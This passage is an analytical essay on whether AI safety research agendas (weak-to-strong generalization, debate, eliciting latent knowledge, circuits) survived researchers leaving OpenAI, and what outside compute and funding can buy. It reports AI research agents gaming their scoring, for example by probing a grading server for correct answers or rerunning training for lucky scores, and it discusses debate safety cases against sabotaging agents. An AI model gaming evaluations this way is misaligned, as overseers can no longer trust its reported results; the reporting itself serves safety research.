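The two papers are weaker evidence that the whole agenda survived. Both deal with models that people could still check, and neither comes close to the automated alignment researcher that OpenAI had promised to build. In 2026 OpenAI put a lot of compute into monitoring its models, and in April it launched a fellowship for outside researchers working independently on safety and alignment. Monitoring is valuable, but it fits the shift towards current models that began when OpenAI disbanded the team.

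### Whether departures changed OpenAI's decisions

The clearest change was to the exit agreements that discouraged former employees from criticising OpenAI. In May 2024, soon after Sutskever and Leike left, reporters revealed that people who refused to sign, as Daniel Kokotajlo had, could lose their shares. Within about a week, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares away and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Press coverage was largely responsible, but it relied on people who had left and were willing to give up money to speak.

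OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, the day that Leike announced his move to Anthropic. Sam Altman was a member until that September, when OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a launch. The timing suggests that the departures added to the pressure to create the committee, though OpenAI had also recently begun training its next flagship model and had its own reasons to set one up.

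Neither change gave Leike what he had asked for, which was more compute and a higher priority for research on future models. Leaving seems to have influenced OpenAI's rules more than its research budget. The influence of people who stayed is harder to judge, because a researcher who talks a manager out of a risky launch usually can't tell anyone about it.

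## Whether the research continues after the move

Leaving OpenAI did little to change how it divided its resources, so the main argument for leaving is that the research itself can continue somewhere else. An agenda has survived a move if it meets four conditions:

- the researchers are still trying to answer the same question;
- anyone who knew the earlier work would recognise the method;
- some of the same people are involved;
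- they have produced new results that build on the old ones.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because results take months or years, while a new employer can announce a team with a familiar name within days. An agenda can meet all four conditions and still be a bad idea.

It is too early to apply this test to Sampura Research, and outsiders can't apply it to Safe Superintelligence, which has published no safety research. There is enough public record to apply it to four older agendas: weak-to-strong generalization, debate, eliciting latent knowledge, and circuits.

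### The original weak-to-strong experiment

Working on the Superalignment team, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small AI model in place of a human supervisor. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers to a task. It then labelled a new set of examples and got some of them wrong.
2. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
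3. They trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers, to find its "ceiling", the score it could reach with perfect teaching.

The strong student model might have copied its teacher, including its mistakes. The researchers hoped that it already understood the task from its earlier training and that the teacher only had to show it what to do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

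PGR = (student score − weak teacher score) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model's ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 75% has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, so its PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher. A high PGR doesn't always mean high accuracy. If the ceiling were 70%, a student with a PGR of 0.9 would still get 31% of the answers wrong.

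The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The largest model had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher.

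No method worked well on all three kinds of task, and the results were much worse for predicting people's preferences. This was a serious weakness because companies use such predictions to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training models on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman AI without further research.

They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. GPT-4 was trained on text by people who could already do the tasks, so its knowledge may have been unusually easy to draw out. A superhuman model will have learned a great deal about how people think, which could make it better at copying human mistakes than GPT-4 was at copying a small model's.

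OpenAI published the code for the experiment, so other researchers could continue the work without hiring anyone from the team. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reported that students closed much of the gap between their teacher and the performance ceiling when that gap was small, but little of it when the gap was large, which is the more worrying case for superhuman AI. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) offered a mathematical explanation of the effect, in which the student's improvement over its teacher roughly equals how much the two still disagree after training. The nonprofit EleutherAI tried several ways to increase this improvement, and only one, a version of OpenAI's confidence method, showed possible signs of consistent success.

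### Weak-to-strong research at Anthropic

Jan Leike continued to work on weak-to-strong generalization at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents research the problem, which combined it with another of Leike's topics, automated alignment research. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this paper and the 2023 one.

The teacher and student were small open-weight Qwen models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst.

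Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. They then set up nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as automated researchers. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, such as studying the model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. The agents chose their own ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments. They shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

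After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One simple method trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another reached 0.78 by estimating where the teacher was likely to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own predictions, and correcting those labels before training.

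The contest was somewhat unequal because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. This let them choose among methods by their scores on the test itself, so the best score probably overstates how well the winning method works. A fairer check is to look at its results on tasks it wasn't developed for. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the method scored 0.94 on judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code.

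Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it was the label-correcting one, which had scored 0.78. The trial therefore didn't test the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their simple way of asking Sonnet for its opinion produced answers too weak to correct the labels. If so, a better way of asking might work, but they had not shown this.

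The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries, but similar cheating would be much harder to detect in research without correct answers to check against.

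The agenda meets all four conditions. The question and the measure of success are the same, two of the original researchers took part, and the 2023 method served as a baseline. The new results are impressive on small models, but they have not yet led to a better way for Anthropic to train a large one.

### Automated research on ten alignment failures

The Superalignment team had hoped to build an automated researcher that could work on alignment in general. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had tests, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which in this study meant agreeing with a user's false beliefs.

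For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a better way to train a small open-weight model. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that scored 40% on one test and 10% on another would score 20% overall. A method that made no improvement on one of the tests would score zero overall, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single flawed test.

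On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further study still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the problems. They had up to eight hours and proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

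This doesn't establish that the agents are better researchers, because the people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison either. In a more informative experiment, they started 30 runs with a human idea, which the agents could develop or drop, and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. Both groups of runs did about equally well, so on these problems the agents seemed to gain little from an expert's suggestion.

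The training that produced the improvements may also have made the models worse at following precise instructions. All ten scored lower on a test of this afterward, and five lost between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten. The study's safeguard against lost abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

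Agents cheated in this study too, and the researchers confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of those, the agent had repeated the same training to try to get a high score by chance. The researchers didn't report any of the 39 as a best method.

The study's last experiment is the closest to Superalignment's original goal. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours, and the best raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. A weaker model had done much of the work of aligning a stronger one, although the gap in ability between them was tiny compared with the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

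For all ten problems, the agents had tests to check whether they were making progress. No such test exists for supervising superhuman AI, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to it.

### Debate

Debate has been studied at more organizations than weak-to-strong generalization. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when all three worked at OpenAI. Two AI systems argue about a question, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a person who couldn't answer the question alone picks the winner. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, training the systems to win should also train them to be honest.

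OpenAI researchers first tried debate with people playing the AI systems. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, Beth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that debaters could win by using ambiguous language, and they proposed a form of cross-examination to stop this. A deeper problem was obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument with an error that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong and still lose, because it can't show the judge which step is wrong.

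Irving had by then moved to DeepMind, where he led the Scalable Alignment Team. Another weakness of the 2018 theory was its assumption that an honest debater could do an impossibly large amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which he wrote there with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, sets out rules under which an honest debater could win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more.

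DeepMind continued to study debate after Irving left for the British institute. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues there published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in which weaker language models judged debates between stronger ones. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser argue for a randomly assigned answer. They were also more accurate after a debate than when answering alone if the debaters had read a text that the judges had not, but on other tasks the results of this comparison were mixed.

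At the British institute, Irving returned to obfuscated arguments. In 2025 he and Brown-Cohen, with Piliouras, published a version of debate called prover-estimator debate. In the original version, two players compete to persuade the judge. In the new one, a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to find the hidden error. The mathematical guarantee holds only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. UK AISI lists ways to improve it among its open problems.

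Irving and his colleagues also worked out what an AI company would have to show to argue that debate had made an AI agent safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does research inside the company and might sabotage it. The company would have to establish four claims: that the agent had become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it would stay honest in use, and that the company could tolerate occasional errors. The second claim depends most on the theory, and prover-estimator debate is an attempt to support it.

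*UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the institute's research agenda, says that theory would be only one part of such a safety case and that experiments must show whether it applies to real models. When the institute published its open problems, nobody had tested prover-estimator debate empirically. The theory of debate had advanced a good deal since 2018, but the experiments had mostly tested older versions. Irving and Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, have since taken debate to their new nonprofit, Resolution, which lists it among its research areas.

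### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's later research is hard to count as a continuation, because he set out the problem only after leaving OpenAI. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, he explained that he left largely to do more theoretical work and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. His nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), published its first report, on eliciting latent knowledge, that December. The test for this agenda is whether the work survived later changes at ARC, including Christiano's departure for the US government's AI institute in 2024.

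ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. If it predicts that they will show the diamond, the diamond may be safe, or the system may expect a thief to tamper with the cameras. The system may know which, but nobody can tell from its prediction. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to reveal what it knows about the diamond itself.

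In 2022 Christiano proposed explaining why the system normally predicts that the diamond will appear, then flagging any prediction it reaches in a different way. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided this into three tasks: defining mathematically what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for what a model does, and checking whether an explanation accounts for a particular prediction. The second looked riskiest because ARC had no simple reason to believe it could find the explanations efficiently.

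ARC then tried a narrower problem, estimating how likely a model is to do something so rare that it may never appear in tests. In its experiments on small language models, the method based on ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter who referred to ARC's agenda as "our agenda" called this a negative result, though not a conclusive one. Methods that examined the model's internals still beat simply running it many times, according to a talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*. ARC went back to theory and to simpler networks.

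ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that since 2025 ARC has concentrated on doing better than random sampling. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent things happen, each with a chance of one in a million. The combined chance is one in 10¹⁸ (a billion billion), so researchers would have to run the model about that many times to expect to see a catastrophe once. If they understood the model well enough to know that the three things were independent, they could estimate each chance separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

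ARC's "matching sampling principle" turns this into a general conjecture. Estimating a network's average output from *n* random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by *n*. ARC believes that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that would let an algorithm do at least as well on average in about the same computing time. The algorithm would have to work from the network's structure, without assuming that inputs it had not checked would behave like those it had.

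ARC has found such algorithms for some simple networks with random weights, where they run more efficiently than sampling. Trained networks are much harder because training builds complicated structure into them. In an overview on ARC's website, a researcher there, speaking only for himself, acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe such structure and use it. He also writes that mechanistic anomaly detection, the 2022 approach, is "mostly on the back burner".

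Christiano came back as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for more than a year, became sceptical of the whole approach and explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*.

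The original agenda has survived only in part. ARC still wants to know when a model is behaving well for the wrong reasons, and still looks for the answer in mathematical explanations of the model. But its researchers now work on a different problem from day to day, and they have set aside the method that once connected their work to the problem of the diamond in the vault. This may be a sensible change, since researchers often replace a plan that isn't working. But ARC's recent results are progress on a different question, and may or may not help with the old one.

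### Circuits

Chris Olah left OpenAI with Amodei's group at the end of 2020, according to *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time. Earlier that year, he and five colleagues had published *Zoom In*, which argued that people can understand how a neural network works by studying its parts. They looked for features, such as a part of the network that responds to curves, and for circuits, the connections through which simple features combine into more complex ones. In an image-recognition network, they found a circuit that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels.

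At Anthropic, Olah's team applied the idea to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) studied very small models and found a circuit that looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow it again. Larger models were harder to analyze, partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

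In 2023 the team trained a second network to separate this jumble into clearer features, and in May 2024 it extracted millions of them from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the team traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found, for example, that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often chose the rhyming word before it began the second line. The researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

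This agenda clearly continued after the move. Olah still leads it, and Shan Carter, one of his co-authors on *Zoom In*, also worked on the later papers. Unlike the weak-to-strong study, the later circuits research required the weights of a commercial model, which Anthropic could provide.

### How the four agendas compare

| Agenda | Same question? | Recognisable method? | People who continued | New results |
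|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Yes | Yes, with AI agents doing the research | Leike, Kirchner | PGR of 0.97 on small models, but no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Debate | Yes | Yes, with new rules | Irving | Stronger theory and mixed experiments |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Partly | Partly | Christiano | Better estimates for simple networks with random weights |
| Circuits | Yes | Yes, adapted to language models | Olah, Carter | Partial explanations of commercial models |

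### What would have happened without the move

A research agenda can continue at the company a researcher leaves. Debate is the clearest example, because OpenAI continued to study it after Irving left, and so did DeepMind after he left there too. His departures spread the idea to more organisations, but Christiano said he would probably have returned to theory earlier if Irving's exit from OpenAI had not left him managing the alignment team. When Christiano left, that team continued under Leike.

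Research on circuits would probably have continued at OpenAI too. Gabriel Goh, who co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, was still there in 2024, when he and several colleagues extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. They used a method similar to one Anthropic had published the year before, so OpenAI also benefited from work that Olah's team did after he left. But OpenAI published the results only weeks after disbanding the Superalignment team, and two of the co-authors, Leike and Sutskever, had already left. It is hard to know how much support such work would have had at OpenAI without competition from Anthropic.

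Work on weak-to-strong generalization would almost certainly have continued somewhere, since the experiment is cheap to run and researchers elsewhere had taken it up within months. But it might not have continued at OpenAI. Pavel Izmailov, a main contributor to the 2023 paper, had moved to research on reasoning while the Superalignment team still existed, according to OpenAI's *Virtual Event*. Bowen Baker stayed at OpenAI and studied how to monitor reasoning models.

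Anthropic's main weak-to-strong experiment used open-weight student models and the kind of Claude agents anyone could pay to use, so another organisation could have run it for a similar sum. Leike's move probably mattered mainly because it gave him a team whose job was to pursue the problem. However, the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and the early version of Opus 4.8 needed Anthropic's cooperation.

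The work on latent knowledge probably depended the most on Christiano leaving OpenAI. He wanted to spend years on theoretical research with no promise of a useful product, and he said OpenAI was the wrong place for it. The agenda has also changed the most since then.

### The agendas nobody hears about

These four cases almost certainly make research look more likely to survive a move than it is. All of them had well-known leaders who could attract money and colleagues, and all produced papers that outsiders can find. A junior researcher who changes employers and quietly switches topics leaves no such record, and neither does a project that ends because the only person who understood it took a job in another field.

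Researchers also tend to publish what worked and omit promising ideas that failed, as Wen and colleagues point out. Their agents, by contrast, recorded every unsuccessful experiment. Outsiders know how far ARC's plan has changed only because ARC has been unusually open about its setbacks.

A fairer test would follow every safety project under way at a company on a particular date, whether or not anyone left to continue it. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for the Superalignment team, because OpenAI has never published a list of any ideas that stalled there. If Leike's team or anyone else later revived one, outsiders could not recognise it.

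## How much money and computing power the work gets outside

Researchers who leave a frontier company may be unable to continue their work because their new organization can't afford the experiments. For some research this is clearly a good reason to stay. But safety research varies enormously in how much compute it needs, and outside funding grew very quickly in 2025 and 2026, so the strength of this reason depends on the amounts involved.

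### What different kinds of research cost

Published costs for safety research are scarce. This table combines the few available with rough estimates at late 2026 prices.

| Kind of research | What it needs | Indicative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Researchers' time and some use of AI models | Mostly salaries |
| Tests of released models | Paid access to the model | About $22,000 for 1,000 one-hour attempts by an AI agent |
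| Experiments on small open-weight models | A few chips | About $18,000 for Anthropic's weak-to-strong study |
| Interpretability on large models | The weights and enough chips to hold them | About $47 an hour to run a model with 400 billion parameters |
| Changes to frontier training runs | A frontier company's cooperation | About $500 million for OpenAI's final runs in 2024 |

Theory may not stay cheap, because AI models can now do useful mathematics. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution, the nonprofit that Geoffrey Irving helped start, plans to buy tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models) and GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments. It doesn't plan any large training runs.

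The estimate for testing released models assumes that an agent costs $22 an hour, as it did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. Longer tasks or a more expensive model would raise the cost.

To study the internals of a large open-weight model, a researcher has to load all of it into the chips' memory. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, the chip many price comparisons use, holds 80 gigabytes. The model alone would fill ten of them, and processing text takes additional memory, so the researcher would probably rent two servers with eight chips each. Running these continuously for a year would cost roughly $410,000. Training a second network to separate the model's features, as Chris Olah's team does, would cost extra.

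Training a frontier model costs far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Safety researchers rarely need a whole training run, because many safety methods change only the last stages of training. But only the company can decide to use a method in its next model.

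In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues for a similar division of labour. Companies would do the alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders would explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. OpenAI would benefit by keeping control of experiments on its best models, but the costs of the research are also a reason to divide the work this way.

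### What $6.5 million buys

Sampura Research, the nonprofit that Rishub Jain started after leaving Google DeepMind, has raised $6.5 million, and its main funder's support covers 18 months. A nonprofit with that much money and time could rent about 100 chips, on these assumptions:

1. It employs ten people at $140,000 a year, the top of the salary range that Timaeus, an alignment nonprofit, advertised in 2025. Over 18 months, salaries come to $2.1 million.
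2. Taxes, benefits and office costs add 30%, or $630,000. That leaves $3.77 million.
3. It spends all the remaining money on renting H100s at $2.95 an hour, the price on November 28 according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). This pays for about 1.28 million chip-hours.
4. Eighteen months contain about 13,140 hours, so the nonprofit could keep 97 chips running the whole time.

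The number of staff and the 30% are guesses, and both affect the result. If each person cost $300,000 a year in total, which is plausible for experienced researchers in San Francisco, the nonprofit could afford 52 chips. With no staff, it could afford 168. Sampura itself will probably rent far fewer than 97, because it also has to pay for AI models and for people to judge their answers.

The rental price is unstable too. The average for an H100 fell from $5.78 an hour in early 2024 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. One-year contracts were cheaper, at about $2.35, but customers typically had to pay a quarter up front. At that price the nonprofit could afford 122 chips.

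For part of 2026, money alone wasn't enough to get computing power. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that chips for immediate use had sold out by early in the year and that the price of one-year contracts had risen by almost 40% in five months. The shortage seems to have eased since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply late in the year, although EconoTimes reported a small rise in the price of H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) found that the five largest developers together probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

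### The gap with OpenAI

OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimate could be off by several hundred thousand in either direction. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training and the rest to serve customers.

If the same split held at the end of the year, OpenAI had about 870,000 chips for research and development, about 9,000 times as many as the nonprofit. A fifth of that would be 174,000 chips, or 1,800 times as many. The gap has probably grown since, because OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

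However, OpenAI promised the Superalignment team far fewer than 174,000 chips, because the pledge covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of that year, and a fifth of those would be about 21,000. The figure could be higher if OpenAI had signed contracts for chips it wasn't using yet.

Even if the team had received only a twentieth of those 21,000 chips, it would have had about 1,000, ten times as many as the nonprofit. So a team can get far less than its company promised and still lose most of its compute by leaving.

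No frontier company is known to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety teams, so the amount they get is unknown. Epoch's estimates separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, and final training runs from other research, but they do not separate safety research from capability research. Even a published percentage would be hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted as safety.

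Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a typical safety researcher loses compute by leaving. The nonprofit's 97 chips equal about 0.01% of OpenAI's research compute, so a group that received less than that at OpenAI would have more compute at the nonprofit. Jain may have been in a similar position at Google, since he expects more resources for his work at Sampura.

### Who pays for research outside

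Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars from investors, but the nonprofits depend mostly on grants. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and bringing people into the field. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its report *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Not all of this pays for research. The funder's technical safety team accounted for more than $150 million of the 2025 grants, according to *Coefficient Giving*, a web page by MATS, which trains safety researchers.

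Coefficient Giving now encourages the organisations it supports to consider larger compute budgets and higher salaries. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years to help Redwood Research expand. Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organisations, and thinks many staff at frontier companies could have more impact that way. A researcher whose agenda loses support today can ask for much more money than Jan Leike could have in 2024.

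Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Of that, $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. The entire grant would rent about 3,100 H100s for two years. Coefficient Giving's whole $1 billion would rent about 39,000 for one year, less than a quarter of the 174,000 that make up a fifth of OpenAI's research compute.

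Other funders don't change the overall situation much. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists nearly $1.8 billion in expected grants for the year, more than half from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The total covers policy work and training as well as research.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes smaller grants through its Alignment Project, which had £27 million when AISI announced the first 60 awards. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing time and expert advice. A £1 million grant spent entirely on H100s would keep about 52 running for a year, so the programme is better suited to theory and small experiments.

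OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million and says its money does not influence which projects the fund selects. The contribution is substantial for the fund, but OpenAI spends $50 billion a year on compute, or $7.5 million about every 80 minutes.

OpenAI also supports outside researchers directly through its Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, according to OpenAI (2026). Five months is long enough for one good experiment but too short for a programme like Superalignment's. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, compute support, mentoring and credits for using OpenAI's models. They get no access to internal systems, and OpenAI expects them to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset, by the end. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after The New Yorker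 reported on the breakup of its safety teams.

Frontier companies and several philanthropies also pay for independent research through a shared fund of more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The forum is an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Some support comes as computing time instead of money. The UK government invited companies to contribute cloud computing to the Alignment Project, and Amazon offered free credits. Credits are less useful than cash because they work only on one provider's machines and can't pay anyone's salary. Public computing programmes, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States, give researchers time on shared machines, but usually as a fixed allocation they have to apply for, which suits a single experiment better than work that needs chips every day.

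### A small budget of one's own

A researcher might prefer to leave even if it means having fewer chips, because a company's managers can withhold a large budget, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did with Superalignment. A nonprofit with money in the bank can decide for itself when to run an experiment.

The nonprofit can also save up for a large experiment. The 1.28 million chip-hours in the example would run 97 chips for 18 months, or 1,000 chips for 53 days. A team at OpenAI could not count on saving up this way because its compute is budgeted quarterly. But after those 53 days the nonprofit would have no money left for compute, so it couldn't repeat the experiment if something went wrong.

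Control over a small budget is valuable when the budget can pay for the research needed to answer the question. It usually can for theory, tests of released models and work on small open-weight models, so researchers doing this work may well be better off outside the frontier companies. Interpretability researchers may be too, if a large open-weight model can stand in for a frontier one.

The argument fails for the most expensive work. Running 20,000 H100s for three months would cost about $129 million, which a nonprofit with full control over $3.77 million can't afford. A researcher with even a one-in-ten chance of getting those chips from a company is more likely to be able to do the work there. The nonprofit's independence is also temporary, since it needs a new grant when its money runs out.

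### Pooling small budgets

Small organisations can combine grants and share equipment. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced that the nonprofit FAR.AI had combined grants from several funders. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $1.44 million over three years for a computing cluster that two research groups in Berkeley would share, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios*. At the current rental price, that grant would rent only about 19 H100s for three years. But researchers rarely need their chips all the time, so each group can use the cluster while the other writes up its results.

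Resolution combined several research groups into one organisation. Its founders expected raising large sums to be easier together than separately. A larger organisation can also spread the cost of computer security, which AI companies may demand before they share their most powerful models. Timaeus, one of the groups that joined, started with a $143,000 grant in 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund chose this example while raising money for more small grants, so it isn't evidence that most small grants lead to anything as large.

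Computing credits are harder to combine. Training a large model usually requires chips that are close together and have very fast connections, so credits from several cloud providers can't be pooled for one large training run. People may also want to run different experiments. The Alignment Project's £27 million could rent about 1,400 H100s for a year if all of it went to computing, but the fund is meant to try many approaches, in subjects as different as cryptography and cognitive science. Spending everything on one large experiment would defeat that purpose.

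Resolution hopes to keep some of this variety by giving its research directors considerable freedom. It also admits that it may make hiring harder for smaller organisations, because experienced researchers are scarce.

### Whether AI agents narrow the gap

AI agents that run experiments let a small budget pay for much more research. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of ten alignment failures, training 1,601 methods for about 30 minutes each on one chip would cost about $2,400 at the current hourly price of an H100. The agents probably cost more. They worked for at most 2,400 hours in total, which would cost about $53,000 at $22 an hour. A nonprofit with $3.77 million could afford dozens of studies on that scale.

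But frontier companies can use agents too, and on a much larger scale. At $22 an hour, the nonprofit's $3.77 million would pay for only about 13 agents working continuously for 18 months, with nothing left for chips. A company with hundreds of thousands of chips could run thousands of agents. It doesn't pay the retail price for its own models, and it can use better ones before anyone else has them.

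Resolution expects most of its impact to come from successfully automating research, "which means lots of tokens". Its founders first aimed to raise $100–150 million and planned to seek at least ten times as much if they could show the approach worked.

Agents therefore help outsiders most with questions they can study on small models. But agents probably widen the overall gap between outsiders and companies, because a company can turn its extra compute into research without hiring more people. Companies also use agents to make their models more capable, so a nonprofit might do twice as much research as it did a year ago and still fall further behind the systems it is trying to make safe.

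More money would not remove every obstacle. Resolution is not confident that automated alignment research will work in time, partly because some of the agents' mistakes will be very hard to catch. People with good research judgement have to decide which questions are worth asking and whether the answers make sense. Coefficient Giving already sees more promising projects than there are people to work on them.

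## What researchers outside can see of the models

Some safety experiments require resources that a grant can't buy, such as unreleased models and records of what a company's AI agents do. A researcher who leaves a frontier company has the same access as any customer, plus whatever a company agrees to show them.

### The access ladder

Access to a model comes in degrees, which form a rough ladder. Each rung opens safety questions that researchers could only guess at before.

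| What the outsider gets | A safety question it opens |
|---|---|
| Public use, through an app or programming interface | How does the model respond to dangerous requests? |
| Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples | How easily can someone undo the safety training? |
| A version without safety training or filters | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Full reasoning text | Did the model plan to cheat, or suspect a test? |
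| Internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it works | Does the model leave something it has worked out unsaid? |
| Weights | What happens when researchers alter the model itself? |
| Training data | Did training reward bad behaviour by accident? |
| Records of internal use | Has the model already acted against its developer's wishes? |

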